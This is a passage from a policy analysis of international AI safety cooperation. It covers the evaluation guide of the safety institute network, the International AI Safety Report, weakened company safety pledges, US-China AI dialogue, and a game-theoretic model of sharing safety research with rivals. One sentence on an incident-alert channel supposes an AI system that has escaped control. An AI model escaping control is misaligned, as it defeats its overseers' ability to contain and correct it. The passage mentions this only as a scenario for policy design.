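The exercise on agents seems to be the network's most recent joint test. Members have since been writing down what they agree on. In February 2026 they published a list of practices and open questions, and in July they published the first full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside testers who use existing tests in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers.

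The guide settles the dispute from the pilot's reading test. Testers who compare models should always mark answers by the same criteria, but whether they should also give each model identical instructions depends on the purpose. Identical instructions suit a test of a particular prompt. To find out the most a model can do, testers should look for the instructions that suit it best and record every change.

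The guide leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. These tests are the closest to the dangers that led governments to set up the institutes, and the network's largest exercise was about agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guides will give particular attention to agents.

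Starting with the easiest subject is sensible, and common test methods, like those for wind turbines, work without penalties. They also suit the member whose methods the others adopt. The guide builds on a draft American standard, and NIST has pointed out that the February list reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. This probably helps explain why an administration so hostile to international bodies stayed in this one.

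### A report, a research agenda and a shared fund

The International AI Safety Report has the widest political support of any joint AI safety work between states. Governments at Bletchley asked for it as a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the writing, and the British institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, named advisers to that edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD.

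The number of countries backing the report fell to 29 for the second edition, in February 2026. China stayed, but the United States declined to back it. More than 100 experts still contributed, and researchers at American universities and companies were free to take part without their government. The report recommends no particular policy, so backing it places hardly any obligation on a government. One of the two leading states withdrew anyway, which suggests that a scientific focus and few obligations are not always enough to keep governments involved.

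The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, lists research priorities that scientists from rival countries could agree on. It came from a conference that Singapore's government hosted the month before, with more than 100 participants from American and Chinese universities, AI companies and public institutes. The priorities fall under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. No state signed it, and it came with no money. It is evidence that Chinese and American researchers see the problems in a similar way, but weaker evidence that their governments will jointly fund work on them.

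The Alignment Project comes closer to pooled funding. The British institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Canada's institute joined, along with a Canadian research organisation, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. By February 2026 funding had reached about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the project had chosen about 60 research teams in eight countries.

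The fund looks rather like the small coalition of payers in the ten-state model. One government organises it and others contribute, so it doesn't need all ten members of the network. American companies pay into it, but the American and Chinese governments do not. Most of the grants have only just begun, so there are few results to judge.

### The promises of the same years

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, declared that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to identify shared risks, support research and meet again. They have kept this promise, largely because it was easy to keep. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the report and the network grew out of the series.

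In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on proposals for common thresholds, the levels at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, in time for the Paris summit. Any common limit on models would need such a threshold, though the threshold itself would not restrict them. China attended but did not sign. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no thresholds. Its declaration dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. A year later, more than 80 governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and mostly about access and economic benefits rather than safety.

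Companies made the most demanding promises. At the Seoul summit 16 of them, later 20, agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Each company was to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By March 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR, an American group that tests AI models.

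The promise to hold back has weakened since. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, citing competitors' progress as one reason. Theory predicts this kind of free riding for emission-style pledges. But these are firms, not states, and several of the frameworks remain in force and have led to testing.

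| Promise | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep meeting and studying the risks (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Kept |
| Propose common thresholds for severe risk (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Dropped |
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | 16, later 20, companies | Kept by a little over half |
| Hold back a model whose risks are intolerable | The same companies | Weakened by at least two |

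No group of leading states has agreed a limit on AI comparable to an emission pledge, such as a cap on computing power, a ceiling on the ability of models, or a halt to a kind of research. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty that the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed, protects human rights and democracy but contains no such limit.

### The United States and China

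The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, came closest to agreeing on a limit in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation covers one narrow use and includes no way to verify compliance, and each government probably wanted human control anyway.

US and Chinese officials had first met to discuss AI in Geneva that May, but did not announce another round. Talks resumed in September 2026 on the sidelines of trade negotiations. The official account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Roytburg's Fortune article, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), called this the countries' first AI dialogue, but it was the first only of Trump's presidency. Trump was publicly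 rejecting new restrictions at the time.

Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House text quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI. Neither government defined an incident or promised to report one in the sentences announcing the channel. Xi also told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

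Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. According to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for pre-release testing of advanced models at Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week. It is unclear whether they did. In a Caixin column of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. Discussing this would be a step toward a common requirement, but the two governments had evidently not taken that step.

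An exchange on testing would be the simplest kind of joint technical work, and would cover the same subjects as the network's guide. The American government would then be sharing methods with China in one forum while using another to counter "authoritarian influence". The two aims can coexist for basic methods, but would be harder to reconcile for tests that reveal what a model can do in war.

### What two or three years can show

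The network has survived, but its age is not evidence of strength. At the failure rate Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found for young organisations, a new one has roughly a 98 percent chance of lasting two years. That sample covers only formal organisations, so the comparison favours the network, but surviving two years would be unimpressive at almost any plausible failure rate.

The network also survived a change of government in Washington, which is more informative. In February 2026, five weeks after Trump's withdrawal order, NIST confirmed that CAISI would keep taking part. This is limited evidence, because it is one decision after one shock, and the network had by then adopted a name and programme that the administration could accept.

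Members have kept up their contributions less evenly. Britain, Singapore and a few others have done most of the published work. The United States moved from leading tests to hosting meetings and supplying draft standards, and it stopped backing the scientific report. Neither the network nor its members publish how many staff they assign to joint work, so a slow decline would be hard to see from outside.

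The useful output so far is translated test questions, open software and a guide, all of which people could keep using if the network closed. Their value would be easier to judge if a government had changed a decision because of a joint test, or if an independent tester had adopted the guide and obtained results that others could reproduce. The guide came out only in July 2026. Test material also goes out of date faster than a method for measuring wind turbines, because developers may train new models on published questions and models soon become too capable for the questions to test them well.

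Over these three years, the joint work between states has lasted better than promises of restraint, which two leading companies weakened in less than two years. But the joint work has mostly been among allies, on subjects that required little sacrifice from them, while the weakened promises came from competing companies. The leading states have not yet signed a limit that could be compared with the joint work.

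## Expert analysis: which AI safety research rival states can share

Joint tests among allies cannot show which research the United States and China could share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what could go wrong if rivals worked together on each research topic. The 22 authors come from Western universities, think tanks and research institutes, and none lists a Chinese affiliation, so the paper describes the risks mainly from a Western perspective.

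### What could go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks. Safety research can make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It can help a rival catch up with the leading state. It can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers estimating how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack would do may need to know how a country's power grid or hospitals protect their networks. Finally, a partner could abuse its access, perhaps by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

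Safety and capability are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones rated highly. Researchers regard this as a safety technique, but it also improves the model's performance. A state that shares such a technique with a rival may therefore help the rival build better models.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against the four risks. They judge that rivals would find it less challenging to cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against cooperating on any of them.

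Verification means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, so it need not reveal anything new about how to build a better model. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle, letting countries photograph each other's territory from the air only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its chips and security systems. A state could also plant a flaw in a jointly developed verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

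Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's steps for assessing a dangerous model or reporting an accident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to steal. The danger is political, because governments and companies often push for international standards that favour their own industries.

Infrastructure is harder to share because it has many uses, and a computer cluster meant for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Sharing software for testing models carries much less risk, and the British and Singaporean institutes already publish theirs.

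Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are difficult to share because they can also help developers make models more capable. To find a model's upper limit, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance. Telling a model to think step by step began as one such technique and is now part of the standing instructions of some commercial systems. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives developers a score to aim for if they want a model with that skill. Tests for biased or false answers are safer to share, as is basic research on whether tests are reliable.

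Bucknall and colleagues based this ranking on argument and conversations with experts, and did not try to measure the benefits of each topic. A topic may be easy to share because it matters little, just as states easily keep treaties that require little of them. A shared glossary would pass all four tests, and so would many documents that change nobody's behaviour.

### What researchers and officials have proposed since

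*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a second conference in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for its view that research on managing AI's risks is often in rivals' common interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Its examples are certain verification methods, standards for managing risk, and evaluations of risk, though Bucknall and colleagues had put evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. The two positions are compatible if states share tests for some risks but not others, but someone would have to decide which tests are safe to share.

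The United States and China have begun with a subject from the easier group. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they agreed on their channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications. Bucknall and colleagues had recommended that states first agree on what an incident is, how serious it must be before anyone reports it, and who should receive which details. The two countries probably still have to settle these questions for their channel.

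Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that some experts thought the two countries could cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, with mistrust as the main obstacle. Bucknall and colleagues expected secrets to leak through cooperation on cybersecurity. An alert system may avoid this problem, because a government can warn a rival that an AI system has escaped control without explaining how it protects its own networks.

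Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials valued the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That could give Washington a reason to keep attending even when the meetings produce little. But Chinese officials can read the same argument, which gives them a reason to say less.

### The ten-state example with a rival

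As with emissions cuts in the original ten-state example, a state will adopt a safety method unprompted only if the benefit to that state is greater than the value of the resources the method uses. Suppose each state that uses the method makes accidents less likely, which is worth 1 to that state and 1 to each of the other nine. If the method takes computing power and engineers' time worth 0.8, every state adopts it.

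Now suppose the method also delays new models, and that losing ground to competitors costs a state another 0.5. Using the method then costs a state 1.3 and gives that state a benefit of 1, so no state adopts it alone, although all ten would gain if they all did. States would need an agreement to use the method and some way to check that others were using it, as they do with emission pledges.

Sharing a method with a military rival can cause a loss that did not arise in the energy example. Suppose the research costs 20 and three allies split the cost equally, paying 6.67 each. One of the other seven states is their rival, and the method would make the rival's AI systems stronger as well as safer. If all ten states use the method, each ally receives 10 and pays 0.8 to use it and 6.67 for the research. Its gain is 2.53, minus whatever it loses from facing a stronger rival. If the allies can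 keep the method from the rival, only nine states use it and each ally gains 1.53.

| Each ally's loss from a stronger rival | Net gain if the rival has the method | Net gain if the allies keep it from the rival | Allies' better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 1.53 | Share with all |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.53 | Share with all |
| 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.53 | Exclude the rival |
| 3 | −0.47 | 1.53 | Exclude the rival |

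The allies exclude the rival once the loss exceeds 1, which is all they gain from the rival being safer. They still do the research, and the other six states still benefit. This looks much like the present network of friendly institutes. But if the method is certain to leak, the allies cannot choose the third column, and at a loss of 3 they would do better not to fund the research.

These figures are based on the unrealistic assumption that every state is equally dangerous. If the rival builds some of the world's most powerful systems, its use of the method might be worth 5 to each of the other states. Excluding it would then make sense only if the loss from including it exceeded 5. This is the main reason to include China, even though it is the partner the United States most fears strengthening.

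The two conditions are in tension, because a method is most likely to be worth using if it makes a model more useful, and a government does not want its rival to have more useful models. The best candidates protect their user without adding to its power. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want these locks, they did not make its missiles more powerful, and the design was simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. It is not clear how many AI safety methods are like this.

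### How AI research differs from energy research

Governments fund much early energy research and own many of the laboratories that do it, so an energy ministry can usually deliver the work it promises. In AI, private companies hold the most advanced models and much of the knowledge of how they work. A government may promise a joint test and then find that the company will not allow it, which makes cooperation between states less likely to last. Published research depends less on governments or companies. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety research, although most of that research has no foreign co-author.

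AI safety tests are easier to copy than clean energy technology. A country that reads a paper on solar cells still needs factories, suppliers and trained workers before it can make cheap panels, but anyone with the right computers can run a published safety test the same day. Safety research results can therefore outlast the group that produced them even more readily than energy results can. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which also covers Chinese companies' safety commitments, already cites the institute network's advice on testing. But easy copying makes states less likely to keep contributing, since a state that stops paying can still download the results. It also makes it hard to exclude a rival.

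Solar panels and batteries became cheap enough that people buy them even if they don't care about the climate. Some AI safety methods also benefit the companies that adopt them, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. Others, such as testing a model for months before release, delay the developer and mostly benefit other people. If the comparison holds, cooperation is more likely to last only on methods that benefit the developer, and companies would probably develop many of those without help from governments.

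A CEM initiative can reasonably run for three years, but developers release new AI models several times a year and test questions soon go out of date, so any particular AI safety project is less likely to last. A body could cope by replacing its projects quickly, as MI did between its two phases, but it would need permanent technical staff, and the institute network has no shared staff of that kind.

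Many advances in AI can help a military rival find targets, write malicious software or plan operations. Governments therefore have reasons to stop sharing that hardly arise in most energy work, such as research on efficient refrigerators. Even when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, new American curbs on AI chips were straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reported that Bessent, the treasury secretary, had said a week earlier that the countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. The risk of helping a military rival is the strongest argument against lasting cooperation, but it is much weaker for accident reports and for tools that only check a claim.

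AI compares poorly with energy on most of these points, and the energy forums have a mixed record. But rivals have a stronger motive to cooperate on AI if they believe an accident in one country could be a catastrophe for the other, whereas a government can leave a forum on air conditioners with little risk to itself.

### A joint laboratory on the model of CERN

Several proposals go much further than sharing documents. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money from its member states to build machines that no university could afford. Supporters of quite different plans draw on its reputation by calling them a "CERN for AI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of laboratory. One would train the most advanced models, and another would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine. Only the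 third, which would be limited to studying how to understand and control AI systems, is mainly for safety research.

The most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* by the Brussels think tank CFG, puts the cost of a laboratory at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, with money from the EU, member countries and companies. The laboratory would study why models behave as they do and how to make them reliable, then use what it learned to build advanced systems. Programme directors would fund outside teams, as they do at the American defence research agency DARPA, while the laboratory's own staff did the work that needed more security. CFG thinks Europe already has the researchers but lacks enough money and computing power in one place. The EU's existing "AI factories" programme spends at most €400 million on computing at each site, enough for about 5,000 of the best chips, when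 companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

This is a serious case for pooling, because some safety experiments need very large models that only a few companies can afford. But the plan is not designed for rivals, since its first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada, and tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology from countries that join later. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue for a single centre modelled closely on the original CERN, and they also want it to restore Europe's technological sovereignty.

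On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched something similar in Paris, on a much smaller scale. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, an expected start in the second quarter of 2027, and an aim of relying less on American and Chinese providers. The funding is about 3 percent of what CFG wanted, but far more than governments have put into the institute network's joint safety work. This suggests that they are more willing to fund competition in AI than joint work on its safety.

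The most common objection to a large laboratory is its cost. Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* compares a separate European plan for €20 billion of computing centres with the roughly $180 billion that each of the largest cloud companies set aside for 2026. CFG's three-year budget is about a fifth of what one of those companies set aside for that single year. A laboratory that studied safety without training its own leading models would need less money, but only if companies let it examine theirs.

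Security is a harder problem for rivals than for allies. A shared cluster gives each partner computing power it could misuse and equipment it could tamper with. CFG's tiers of membership would reduce the danger by keeping less trusted countries away from sensitive work, but in a laboratory that included the United States and China, each would want the other in the lower tier.

Choosing a site is also difficult, because the host controls the building, the electricity and the visas. CERN's founders considered Danish, Dutch, French and Swiss sites and soon settled on Geneva. A neutral country could host an AI laboratory too, but it would need advanced chips. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* called for about 200,000 of them in no more than five places. The United States restricts exports of these chips to keep its lead over China, so it would have to approve the equipment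 of a laboratory where Chinese scientists worked.

A joint AI laboratory would also need the cooperation of private companies, whereas CERN never had to persuade a private owner to hand over a better particle accelerator. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that merging the leading AI developers would be far harder than creating a new institution, and that a new laboratory without them would be two or three generations behind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more open to the idea than this suggests. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him at Davos that January as saying that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared human-level AI. He also said he would probably support a pause, in answer to a question that assumed every other company had agreed to one.

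In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage supports a joint laboratory but thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that suits companies and governments. Writing one would take time. CERN took about three and a half years to go from a proposal in 1949 to an agreed convention and budget, before anyone had built anything, according to the dates in Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*. ITER, the fusion project in which rival powers pool their resources, is nine years behind schedule. At that pace, a joint AI laboratory would open to study systems that did not exist when it was planned.

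### Groundwork for limits, or a substitute for them

Supporters of joint research often see it as a first step toward binding limits. States will not sign a limit they cannot check, and they are more likely to trust a method they helped develop. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two years later the governments finally ratified a treaty limiting the size of such tests.

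*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a similar path for AI. The United States and China would begin by monitoring developments, exchanging information and opening secure channels between officials. They would then fund safety research and prototypes of verification tools, make commitments and invest in shared research facilities. A formal agreement would come in the fourth stage. The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 resemble the beginning of this plan, although neither government has said it is following such a plan.

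Joint research might also be worthwhile if the limits never come. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that it could succeed even where other initiatives fail, since whoever learns to control very advanced AI has an interest in rivals learning it too. But the paper also warns that a race would take time and money away from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to work together. If so, some restraint may have to come before the deeper kinds of research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists shared safety research among possible ways to slow a race, but only as a question for study.

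The opposing view is that research gives governments something agreeable to do instead of something difficult. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that enforcement and political will are in shortest supply. It proposes a treaty that sets "red lines" now, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under this plan, technical details can wait, as they did in the EU's AI Act, which became law before officials had settled every threshold.

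Much of this dispute depends on how good today's safety methods are. More research will not help much if developers already know how to make powerful systems safe but do not bother. But OpenAI has acknowledged that current methods "won't scale" to much more powerful systems, and CFG cites this remark in support of its laboratory. If OpenAI is right, a treaty could halt or delay such systems, but making them safe to build would require research.

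The historical examples are less clear than either side suggests. In the case of the Joint Verification Experiment, the two governments had agreed on the limit in a 1974 treaty, 14 years before they tested how to check it. In the critics' example of the ozone agreements, the commitment to research came before the limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed governments to research and exchange information, and the Montreal Protocol set limits two years later. In energy, the Asia-Pacific Partnership gave Australia's leaders an excuse to stay out of Kyoto for a while, but it did not bind their successors.

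Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, called for closer coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The US government can exchange testing methods with China while rejecting limits on AI, so the existence of the dialogue doesn't support either leader's position.

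The topics the two governments choose would be better evidence of what they intend. Testing guides are useful whether or not anyone agrees on a limit, but a tool that proves to a foreign government how much computing power went into a model has far fewer uses without one. A state that paid to develop such a tool with a rival would therefore probably be considering a limit.
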